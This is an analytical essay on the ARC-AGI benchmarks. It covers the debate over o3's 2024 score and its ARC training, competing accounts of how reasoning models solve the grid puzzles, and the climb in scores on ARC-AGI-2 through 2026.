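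Bober-Irizar then sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Earlier models struggled with puzzles of more than 512 cells, while o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,024. People's success rates didn't depend on grid size. To test the effect of size directly, he took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on its first try and duplicated every row and column, which quadruples the grid's size but leaves the rule much the same. o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

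If grid size matters this much, a model that gets somewhat better at keeping track of a long grid could go from failing most of the puzzles to passing most of them without a comparable improvement in reasoning. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated the gain from o3. He could not run the enlargement test on o3 because he had no access to it, but the experiment is still stronger evidence about the format than Chollet's reply to Patel that small grids are easy to write out as text. If part of o3's gain came from reading grids better, the gain is weaker evidence of improved reasoning, and the low scores before it were weaker evidence that language models had no fluid intelligence, as Chollet had argued.

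### The 300 training puzzles

ARC Prize labelled the model it had tested "tuned", explaining that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 puzzles). OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

The original disclosure covered only the training puzzles, but later accounts misstated it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) refers to "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and Ord wrote of 75% of the "public test set". Both versions make it sound as if OpenAI had trained o3 on test questions.

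The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, collected critics' objections in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. In his view, OpenAI's video gave viewers the impression that o3, like a person, had attempted the puzzles without first practicing on hundreds of others, and Altman added to the confusion by saying that the company had not targeted the test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said he had hoped that models approaching AGI would no longer need training on a specific task. Another scientist, Adan Becerra, said it would have been best to test the model without the ARC training, and according to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed.

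Mitchell had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need hardly any training on it. So she had been disappointed by the winning entries in the 2024 contest, which relied on far more ARC training than o3 apparently did.

The harshest charge came in a forum post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, whose writer argued that the training had turned a test of adaptation into one of memorized rules, and that if o3 could do as well without that training, OpenAI would have published that score. Readers replied that the public training set exists for training, and that nobody had complained when an earlier leading system trained on ARC puzzles while solving them. The writer withdrew the outright accusation of cheating but still thought it unfair to compare o3's score with those of models that had no such training.

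OpenAI employees said the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and the company had not made a special version of the model for the test. Chollet said the training set is meant to be used for adapting a model. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic puzzles to raise its score.

These replies address the charge of cheating and also bear on whether Chollet was consistent. In June he had ruled out mass-produced practice puzzles, and o3's score met that standard if he was right about the synthetic data, which only OpenAI could confirm.

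The complaint about comparisons is harder to answer. Marcus noted that the graphs from OpenAI and Chollet left out stronger results from other researchers, including a group at MIT whose score was about halfway between o1 and o3. Jeremy Berman's program had already scored 53.6% on the leaderboard for commercial models. At its smaller setting, o3 scored 22 points higher than Berman's program, half its lead over o1.

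### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested, which is now called o3-preview. In ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private set, the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first.

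According to OpenAI, the released o3 had less test-time compute than the preview, accepted images as well as text, and had extra training for chat and other products. The company also said it had not trained this model directly on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public puzzles are widely available online. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the new model was smaller.

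With so many changes at once, the drop from 76% to 53% doesn't show how much the 300 training puzzles had helped. The released model is still the closest thing to the experiment Becerra wanted. Without direct training on ARC, and at a much lower cost, it beat o1 by about 20 points. Ord estimated that it kept around half of the preview's gain over o1. So the ARC training can't account for the whole December jump, though the public never got the model tested that month. In a later comparison of reasoning models from the major companies, ARC Prize still recommended the released o3 to anyone who wanted the highest accuracy and didn't mind the cost or the wait.

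### Chollet's concession

Chollet's ARC Prize post of 20 December was warmer than his earlier writing on language models would suggest. He called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and was arguably approaching human-level performance on ARC puzzles. He denied that the score came just from brute-force computation. Although o3 was still too expensive to compete with people, he expected costs to fall quickly and told readers to plan for competition with human work fairly soon.

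This was a real concession, because two months earlier Chollet had still denied that language models could adapt to novelty. OpenAI had gone from 18% with o1-preview to 75.7% with o3 in three months. Knoop's prediction that no commercial lab would solve ARC had also failed, unless a solution counted only if it was cheap and open enough to win the grand prize, which o3 was not. Chollet didn't mention his June forecast in the post.

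OpenAI had disclosed some training on ARC but gave no details. A skeptic who mainly wanted to protect his thesis could have dismissed the score on those grounds, but Chollet did not.

Chollet held on to several claims in the same post. He wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", and cited its failures on easy puzzles as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. He repeated that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". By his criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

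Chollet also predicted that ARC-AGI-2, the harder version then in preparation, might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would still get over 95% without training. The released o3 scored well below that, under 3%, at the settings that ARC Prize could fully test.

Chollet still described ordinary language models as having no fluid intelligence. He argued that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results, and that the improvement "proves that architecture is everything". That claim went beyond what he knew, because OpenAI had not disclosed o3's architecture. Later in the post, he admitted that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched for a program written in natural language.

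### How others read the post

Many enthusiasts took the post as a reversal. Some readers on discussion forums considered praise from the best-known critic of language models stronger evidence of progress than the score itself. Marcus complained in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025* (2024) that o3's fans were quoting Chollet's praise and that almost none of them seemed to have reached his caveats, which Marcus called the most important part. Marcus found the result impressive but thought neural networks still had their old problem of generalizing poorly beyond situations like those in their training data.

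Marcus was right that others had quoted Chollet selectively, but he did the same by emphasizing the caveats over the concession. The caveats concern whether o3 is AGI, which Chollet had never expected a high ARC score to establish. On the narrower question of whether a model could adapt to a new task at all, Chollet had changed his answer from no to yes. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) started from Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence and argued that o3 was not AGI, as Chollet had already said.

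Willison drew a different conclusion from Chollet's account and wrote that he wasn't sure whether o1 and o3 still qualified as language models. His reading is the closest to Chollet's own position. Chollet wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", so he could still maintain that language models can't adapt while accepting that o3 can, because it is something more than a language model. He had allowed for such an exception before o3 existed.

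Not counting o3 as a language model protects Chollet's theory but makes it less interesting. Most people would call o3 a language model with additional training, and anyone who had listened to Chollet in June and concluded that the big AI companies were nowhere near fluid intelligence would have been badly misled. Whether or not o3 counts as a language model, a commercial company had built a system that he said could adapt to new tasks.

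Chollet restated his position in a Bluesky comment in early January 2025, which Willison reproduced on 6 January. He wrote that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He had designed it as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, so a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Passing it showed that a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence", but showed "rather little about how intelligent your system is", or how close it was to human intelligence.

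This is a clearer concession than anything in the December post, because it uses the term "fluid intelligence," which Chollet had always denied to language models. But it treats a percentage as pass or fail, and Chollet gave no passing score, so it is unclear whether o1 had already passed. In the December post, he had written that brute-force enumeration could reach up to 50%, and that a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs now scored 81% on the private set. If simple programs can score that high, a high score alone can't show that a system has fluid intelligence. Chollet's verdict on o3 therefore depended heavily on his guess about how the model found its answers.

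## Chollet's program-search account of o3 and the tests of it

On the day he announced o3's success, Chollet guessed that the model searched for a new program to fit each puzzle, which he thought ordinary language models could not do. If he was right, the December score was a success for program search, the approach he had recommended for years, and he could keep his low opinion of ordinary language models. But on the same day, a researcher who trains language models argued that o3 did no such search.

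### A search through chains of thought

In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model retrieves a stored program that matches the prompt and runs it once. In the ARC Prize post of 20 December, he wrote that to solve a new problem, a system also has to combine stored programs into a new one, and that OpenAI's o-series models could do this.

The new program, in his account, is a chain of thought. "Find the largest shape, then paint it red" is a program in English, and a language model can carry it out much as a computer carries out code. Chollet suggested that o3 explores a large number of such plans while working on a puzzle, backtracking when one goes badly. He presumed that some kind of evaluator model guides the exploration by judging how promising a plan is.

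He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero can't examine every sequence of moves, so a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning in the positions they lead to. The program follows the best branches furthest and uses the results to update its estimates of the earlier moves, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In Chollet's version, the language model suggests steps of reasoning instead of moves, and the evaluator judges them. He noted that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was researching this idea.

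The small puzzle below, in which digits stand for colours, resembles one from ConceptARC, a collection of easy ARC-style puzzles.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 5 8 | 5 |
| Example 2 | 4 4 6 4 4 | 6 |
| Example 3 | 7 4 1 | 4 |
| Test | 1 7 3 | ? |

The intended rule is "output the colour in the middle", so the answer is 7. Suppose an ordinary model has seen many odd-one-out exercises, and example 2 looks like one of them. The model retrieves the routine for finding the odd one out and applies it to 1 7 3. All three digits are different, so the routine gives no clear result and the model gives a plausible answer. It never checks whether the routine fits examples 1 and 3.

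A searching system would try several plans. "Output the second digit" works for examples 1 and 3 but gives 4 instead of 6 in example 2, so the evaluator gives it a low score and the system drops it. "Output the odd one out" works only for example 2. The system then returns to rules based on position, since one had worked twice, and tries "output the middle digit". This fits all three examples and the evaluator scores it highly, so the model applies it to the test row and writes 7.

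Chollet saw this as a form of the program search he had been recommending, but with two shortcomings. First, a computer can't run a plan written in English. Greenblatt's software could run a Python program on the example grids and check whether the output matched, whereas o3 had to rely on another model's evaluation of each plan, which might be wrong on unfamiliar problems. Second, unlike AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself, o3 could not learn to write and judge plans on its own. Chollet thought it depended on chains of thought that people had written and experts had labelled.

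Chollet's point about running programs is weaker for ARC because a model can apply a rule such as "output the middle digit" to each example within its chain of thought and compare the results with the given outputs. It may make mistakes on a large grid, but the examples still provide a check that doesn't depend on an evaluator's judgment.

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that does search through programs written in English. His earlier software used language models to write hundreds of Python functions, ranked them by how well they did on the examples, and developed better ones from the best. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, he kept essentially the same method but replaced the Python with written instructions, because many of the new rules would have needed long and brittle code. In Berman's system, software outside the model does the searching, whereas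 Chollet was guessing that something similar went on inside o3.

### One model and a majority vote

Nathan Lambert, who worked on training language models at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed with Chollet within hours. In *OpenAI's o3* (2024), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called the references to tree search misguided but understandable. He wrote that many brilliant people found it hard to accept that o1 and o3 could each be a single language model generating one token after another.

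Lambert had made the same mistake when OpenAI released o1, guessing that it used a shallow search at test time, with a verifier checking each step. By early December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he was arguing that all the search could happen during training.

In this account, the model picks up habits such as backtracking during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, like maths questions and programming tasks that come with tests. Lambert suspected that when the model kept failing, OpenAI used other language models to find where a chain went wrong and write a better continuation, so that the model also learned to recover from mistakes. He had seen a crude version of this behaviour in a model that he and his colleagues rewarded only for correct final answers. When they trained it for too long, it began to write "wait,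 let me check that" several times in one chain.

Given the puzzle above, such a model might propose the second digit, find that this fails on example 2, try the odd one out, reject that too, and settle on the middle digit. The text would contain the false starts and backtracking of a search, but one network would have written it from beginning to end, with no parallel branches and no evaluator.

The cost of the o3 runs had made a hidden search seem likely. Chollet said o3 used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle because it had to explore "an enormous number of paths through program space". Lambert calculated that at about $5,000 per puzzle and $60 per million tokens, o3 would have written some 80 million tokens per answer, far more than any model could fit into one chain. But ARC Prize had also reported 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which reduces the estimate to about 78,000 tokens per attempt.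 The actual count was about 56,000, which is two and a half times what o1 used at its high setting but still short enough for a single chain.

Other people had drawn the same inference. In the forum thread *o3*, one commenter wrote that o3 "definitely" generated a tree of reasoning, because it couldn't otherwise have used so much computation on one puzzle. The commenter later posted a correction after hearing that o3 might instead write a thousand separate chains of reasoning and give the most common answer.

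A vote like this can raise a score without any search. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a puzzle in 55% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 45%. With six attempts, the majority is right about 59% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With 1,024 attempts, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, extra attempts make the result worse. Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be the final one, but it can't produce an answer that the model rarely reaches. If o3 used a plain vote, its separate chains reached the right answer more often than any other on the puzzles it solved in the larger run.

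OpenAI's employees also supported the simpler account. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the o-series models were still "just" language models with reinforcement learning added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. He attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of that training. The research group Epoch AI worked out from a graph in OpenAI's presentation that o3 had received ten times as much training computation as o1, most likely in the reasoning phase. Lambert told an Interconnects reader that many people at OpenAI had given him "a nod of approval" when he abandoned the search theory.

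Informal signs of agreement are weak evidence, and a company has reasons to be vague about its methods. But McAleese's statement is direct, and the only outside support Chollet cited was Hassabis's hint about a different company.

ARC Prize reported that o3 took 1.3 minutes per puzzle at the smaller setting, which fits the single-chain account less well. If the six attempts ran at the same time, each produced its 56,000 tokens at about 700 tokens a second. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, or about 70 tokens a second for attempts of the same length. Parallel branches within each attempt could explain the higher speed, but so could faster hardware, and the published times may not be reliable.

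A reader of Lambert's earlier post proposed a compromise. During training, developers could have a model generate several answers, pick the best, and write chains that start with a worse answer and then switch to the better one. A model trained on these chains would imitate a search without performing one. The proposal is compatible with what McAleese said, and it would mean that Chollet was right that search was important but wrong about when it happened.

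### DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, with their weights and an account of their training. Outsiders could now study the kind of system that OpenAI kept secret. Vector Institute's *DeepSeek-R1* describes the four stages of R1's training. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on example chains of thought, applied reinforcement learning for reasoning, fine-tuned the model again on a broader range of material, and finished with reinforcement learning to match human preferences. It trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning.

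In ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), Knoop tested both models on the semi-private puzzles and compared them with OpenAI's o1.

| Model | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium setting | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

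Knoop labelled all of these "no search" and o3 "search + sampling". He could rely on DeepSeek's paper for R1, but he was guessing about the OpenAI models and said that OpenAI's secrecy left no other option.

R1-Zero is evidence against Chollet's claim that such systems depend on human-written reasoning. Without any, it came within two points of R1 on ARC and scored 71% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with R1's 76%. Knoop concluded that a model doesn't need human examples in fields where a computer can check the answers, though he thought they still helped it to reason in other fields. He also expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human examples.

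OpenAI had already said something similar about o1. In a statement that Lambert quoted in early December, the company said it had found that a model trained to improve its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people. Chollet could have known this when he wrote his post.

The R1 results don't settle whether o3 used search. A supporter of Chollet could argue that DeepSeek's models, which are known to write single chains, scored far below o3. In April 2025 ARC Prize still held that typical single-chain systems levelled off at around 30%, and that standard chains of thought could not easily explain the released o3's score of 53%. It suggested that OpenAI might have found a better way of sampling answers, but said this was also speculation.

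Later open models are better evidence of what a single chain can do. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator and used it to make 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles on 16 themes, such as "inside and outside" and "count". They ran only models with public weights, at the developers' recommended settings for ordinary use, so there was no hidden search. Alibaba's 2025 reasoning model Qwen3-32B solved 10.5% of the test grids, and its slightly smaller 2026 successor, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5%.

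That 53-point gain is larger than o3's gain over o1. These puzzles are not the ones o3 faced, and Alibaba may have trained the newer model on similar grids, so the comparison can't show what OpenAI did in 2024. But it does show that a model can improve greatly on unfamiliar grid puzzles without searching at test time, which removes much of the reason to assume that o3 searched.

### How reasoning models solve the puzzles

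Pfister and Jud accepted Chollet's account of o3 and used it to criticize the model. They argued that ARC puzzles have two features that make them unusually easy to solve by trial and error. A solver can build every rule from a small, fixed set of operations, and it can test a rule on the example pairs before submitting an answer. It can therefore try huge numbers of poor guesses until one fits.

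Most real problems don't allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who tries out different ways of taking a bend may crash. A simulation helps only if somebody already knows the situation well enough to build one. Pfister and Jud also pointed out that deciding how to represent a problem is often the hardest part of solving it, and that ARC does this for the solver. They concluded that o3 owed its score to knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

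This is a good criticism of the test but a doubtful description of o3. Pfister and Jud ran no experiments on the model, and the token counts don't suggest massive trial and error. At the smaller setting, o3 wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. If stating and checking a rule takes 200 tokens, o3 could have tried fewer than 1,700 rules per puzzle. ARC Prize had estimated that Greenblatt's method would need over 100 million programs. A solver that gets three quarters of the puzzles right after considering so few rules must be very good at coming up with plausible ones.

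Adding explicit search to other models did not easily solve the puzzles that o3 missed. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) reports attempts on puzzles that o3 had failed even in its larger run. On five of them, Monte Carlo tree search and majority voting solved none, while BARC, a system built around artificially generated ARC puzzles, solved one. Because o3's failures are a selection of hard cases for language models, these results are only weak evidence about how o3 solved the other puzzles.

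Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested the models more directly, by asking them for their rules. Mitchell (2023) had concluded from an earlier ConceptARC study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, that GPT-4 lacked robust abstraction at anything like a human level. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC's 480 test problems to the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model got one attempt per problem and had to state its rule along with the output grid. With the grids as text and a medium amount of reasoning, o3 solved 77%, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73%.

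The researchers then classified the rules by hand as intended by the puzzle's designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. On the ConceptARC puzzle about the middle colour, o3 gave the intended rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the small version above, this rule fits all three examples but gives 3 instead of 7 on the test row. In the real puzzle, it happened to produce the right answer. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of sorting them, because the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours.

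When o3 could also use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. Nobody has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours. When the researchers ran the models on 48 of the problems three times, only about 55% of the rules fell into the same category every time, so Claude's odd rule isn't evidence of a fixed strategy.

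A model's stated rule may not describe how it found the answer, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the output grid followed the rule. If the stated rules are a fair guide, o3 found the intended idea in most of the puzzles it solved. Even the bad rules are hard to reconcile with the memorization thesis. Claude is unlikely to have had a stored routine for returning the second smallest of the least frequent digits. The rule was a poor abstraction, but Claude seems to have built a new program from simpler operations to fit the examples it was given, which Chollet had said language models could not do.

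The same study bears on Chollet's concern that o3 could not run its programs. If that was a serious handicap, access to Python should have helped, but the models scored lower with it on text grids. o3 fell from 77.1% to 75.6%, and the other two models lost between five and six points. These are easy puzzles, and a model that can use Python won't necessarily use it to test its rule, but the inability to run code was not what held the models back.

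Reading the grids was a much bigger problem. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it solved only 5.6% of them without Python and 29% with it. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40%, so it sometimes found the rule but still produced the wrong grid. Bober-Irizar had found something similar with text. When he doubled the rows and columns of puzzles that o1-mini had solved, it failed most of them. He had also found that earlier models did up to twice as well when they could try each puzzle column by column as well as row by row.

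Rule search alone can't easily explain these results, because the enlarged puzzles were no harder to describe. Chollet could answer that, in his account, the model must also carry out the program it finds, which is harder on a large grid. That answer is fair, but a model can get better at carrying out programs without getting better at searching for them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that perception is the bottleneck in this whole family of tests. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest why switching from text to images doesn't solve the problem. An image keeps the grid's layout but can blur the cells when they don't line up with the patches the model divides it into.

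The number of steps in a rule also affects performance. According to Vahdati and colleagues, more than 90% of systems solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that require one simple, uniform change, but success falls below 10% on those that need several steps of abstract reasoning. Both a program search and a single chain of thought would show this pattern, since each extra step multiplies the number of combinations to search and gives a chain of thought another chance to make a mistake.

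Mondorf and colleagues tested how reliably a model understands a rule by giving each puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual one or two. The best model solved 63.5% of the individual grids but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that either understood each rule completely or missed it would have scored about the same on both measures. The models must often have made mistakes applying a correct rule or found a rule that worked for only some of the grids.

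Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found it was similar for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the rules and themes were quite different. This fits Chollet's picture of a stock of reusable programs, but it doesn't show how the models combine them.

### Whether search rescues the memorization thesis

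Chollet's later descriptions of o3 and its successors were less specific. In a 2025 talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that AI research had shifted to test-time adaptation in 2024. He counted both "chain-of-thought synthesis" and program synthesis as forms of it. *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper in which he and his colleagues introduced the test's second generation, lists chain-of-thought synthesis as a kind of test-time search.

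By the end of 2025, Chollet's attention had moved to refinement loops. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) called them the defining theme of the year. ARC Prize gave examples of loops that refined programs written in English as well as in Python.

None of this requires an evaluator or a comparison with AlphaZero. If writing a chain of thought is itself a search, then Lambert's single model searches too, and he and Chollet disagree mostly about the word "search". That makes Chollet's account easier to defend but less useful for separating o3 from ordinary language models, which can also write chains of thought.

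The December version did separate them, and it offered a way to save the memorization thesis. It held that ordinary language models only retrieve and that o3 scored well because OpenAI added a search, so the score is not new evidence about language models. The evidence for an added search was never strong, but the argument is weak even if Chollet was right about the search. A search could assemble new programs from stored steps, but o3 could consider only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so it had to select promising steps in puzzles it had never seen. In Chollet's account, the language model did most of this selection, which means it was doing more than retrieving.

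If Lambert was right, the argument fails outright, because a single network with fixed weights adapted to new puzzles by writing text. Chollet's statement that "architecture is everything" would be wrong, or at least unsupported, since more reinforcement learning on the same kind of model would account for the gain. The inability to adapt would be a fault of language models trained in a certain way and expected to answer at once, not of language models in general.

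Much of Chollet's position survives even then. He had said that making models bigger would not be enough, and according to The Decoder's report of his talk, the enormous GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only once models used computation at test time to work on each puzzle. It is also still useful to think of a chain of thought as a program that the model writes and then follows, whether or not anything searches among alternative programs.

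The numerical shortcuts and the uneven results across ten test grids give some support to ARC Prize's view of o1, that such models memorize patterns of reasoning instead of answers. Even if this view is right, a model that can combine memorized patterns well enough to solve most of a set of new test grids has at least a little of what Chollet calls fluid intelligence. Chollet accepted as much in the January 2025 comment that Willison reproduced. To draw that conclusion about o3, he only had to rule out brute force, and o3 had room to try too few rules for brute force, whether or not it ran a search.

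## ARC-AGI-2: from near zero to saturation, 2025 to 2026

By January 2025 Chollet had accepted that o3 had some fluid intelligence, but ARC-AGI-1 was too easy to show how much. On 24 March, ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and wrote in the launch post that beating it would take both high adaptability and high efficiency (ARC Prize, 2025). Reasoning models could solve almost none of its puzzles that spring. Twenty months later, a contest program with no internet access solved 91% of the hidden puzzles.

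### Rules that have to be combined

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids, the handful of examples and the two guesses. Its designers mainly wanted to remove puzzles that a computer could solve by trying every short program. The winner of the 2020 contest solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but *ARC-AGI-2* reports that all of that year's entries together solved 49%, mostly with variations of brute-force search. Nearly half of the original test may therefore have required little abstract reasoning. ARC Prize removed every evaluation puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved.

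The designers then wrote puzzles that combine rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to place them in order. Some puzzles define their own symbols, so that a rectangle with two holes may give the colour for every shape that has two holes. In others, how the rule applies depends on a detail of the grid, such as an outline colour that determines whether shapes stack on the left or the right.

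A row of digits is enough to illustrate a rule that depends on a detail.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 0 7 0 | 1 7 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 2 0 5 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 5 |
| Example 3 | 1 0 6 0 0 | 1 6 0 0 0 |
| Test | 2 8 0 0 0 | ? |

The first digit gives a direction. After a 1, the other colour slides left, and after a 2 it slides to the right-hand end, so the answer is 2 0 0 0 8. "Slide the colour left" fits two of the three examples but fails on the test. A search program with 100 basic operations can try every one-step rule in 100 attempts. This rule has a condition and two one-step branches, so with 100 possible conditions there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations. The real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also have larger grids and more objects than those in ARC-AGI-1.

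ARC Prize also tested people properly for the first time. It paid 407 members of the public $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at candidate test grids and got 62% right. Their scores had no clear relationship to their occupation or their experience with programming, maths or puzzles, which supports the claim that the test doesn't depend on specialist knowledge. ARC Prize then sorted the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, and average human accuracy on the three sets differed by no more than one percentage point.

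The claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. ARC Prize had discarded the puzzles that failed this check. The launch post gives the average person's score as 60%. Chollet had predicted that a smart person would get over 95% without training. The panel's average neither contradicts nor supports his prediction, because ARC Prize hadn't selected people for ability.

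From then on, ARC Prize published the cost of every result along with the score. It put the human cost at $17 per puzzle, including attendance fees, though it thought people could do the work for $2 to $5.

### The first scores

Most of the scores below come from *ARC-AGI-2* and date from May 2025. The row for GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model, comes from the launch post.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
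|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Brute-force search program from 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize regards scores below 5% as noise. For example, the smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.0% in March and 3.0% in May at the same setting. The table therefore can't rank these systems on ARC-AGI-2, and o3 no longer had the large lead it held on the first test.

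In ARC Prize's December 2024 post, Chollet forecast that the o3 preview would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. Based on puzzles carried over from ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize estimated that the preview would score about 4% at the smaller setting and perhaps 15 to 20% if OpenAI spent thousands of dollars per puzzle. The released o3 also scored well below 30%. Chollet's forecast seems to have been right and, if anything, too high.

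However, the low scores came from a test built around the models' weaknesses. ARC Prize had studied how reasoning models failed and written puzzles to exploit those failures, and no leading model had solved the examples in the launch post. The results showed that many puzzles were still manageable for people and nearly impossible for AI, which was what Chollet had set out to demonstrate. They were much weaker evidence of how reasoning models would do on unfamiliar problems that nobody had chosen with those models in mind.

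### The climb and the refinement loop

ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years, but scores on ARC-AGI-2 began to climb within months. The table combines results from ARC Prize with figures from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Reported | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
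|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | Semi-private | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | NVARC, 2025 contest winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |
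| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | Public | 75% | Under $8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | Private | 91.25% | Not reported |

The 75% for GPT-5.2 isn't directly comparable with the rows above it, because the public puzzles and their answers are online.

Poetiq, a small AI company, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, at about 38 times the cost, without training a new model. It put Gemini in a refinement loop, the method Greenblatt had used with GPT-4o.

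One of the clearest examples is Eric Pang's system, which won a runner-up paper prize in the 2025 contest. It prompts a language model to write many Python programs, runs them on the example grids and uses the results to inform the next round. On the row puzzle above, a first program might slide every colour left. It gets examples 1 and 3 right, but on example 2 it returns 2 5 0 0 0 instead of 2 0 0 0 5. The system can use that error to guide a revision, and the next program might check whether the first digit is a 1 or a 2. The loop continues until a program reproduces every example. The system also saves useful code in a library, so it could reuse a routine for sliding colours in later puzzles.

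*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 26.0% for Pang's system and 29.4% for Berman's. Berman's system, which used xAI's Grok-4, is similar to Pang's and writes its programs in English. Both scored well above the results from spring 2025.

A loop can also run inside a neural network, without any written programs. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the top paper prize with the Tiny Recursive Model, which holds a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the notes to improve the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The model has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial model, but it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

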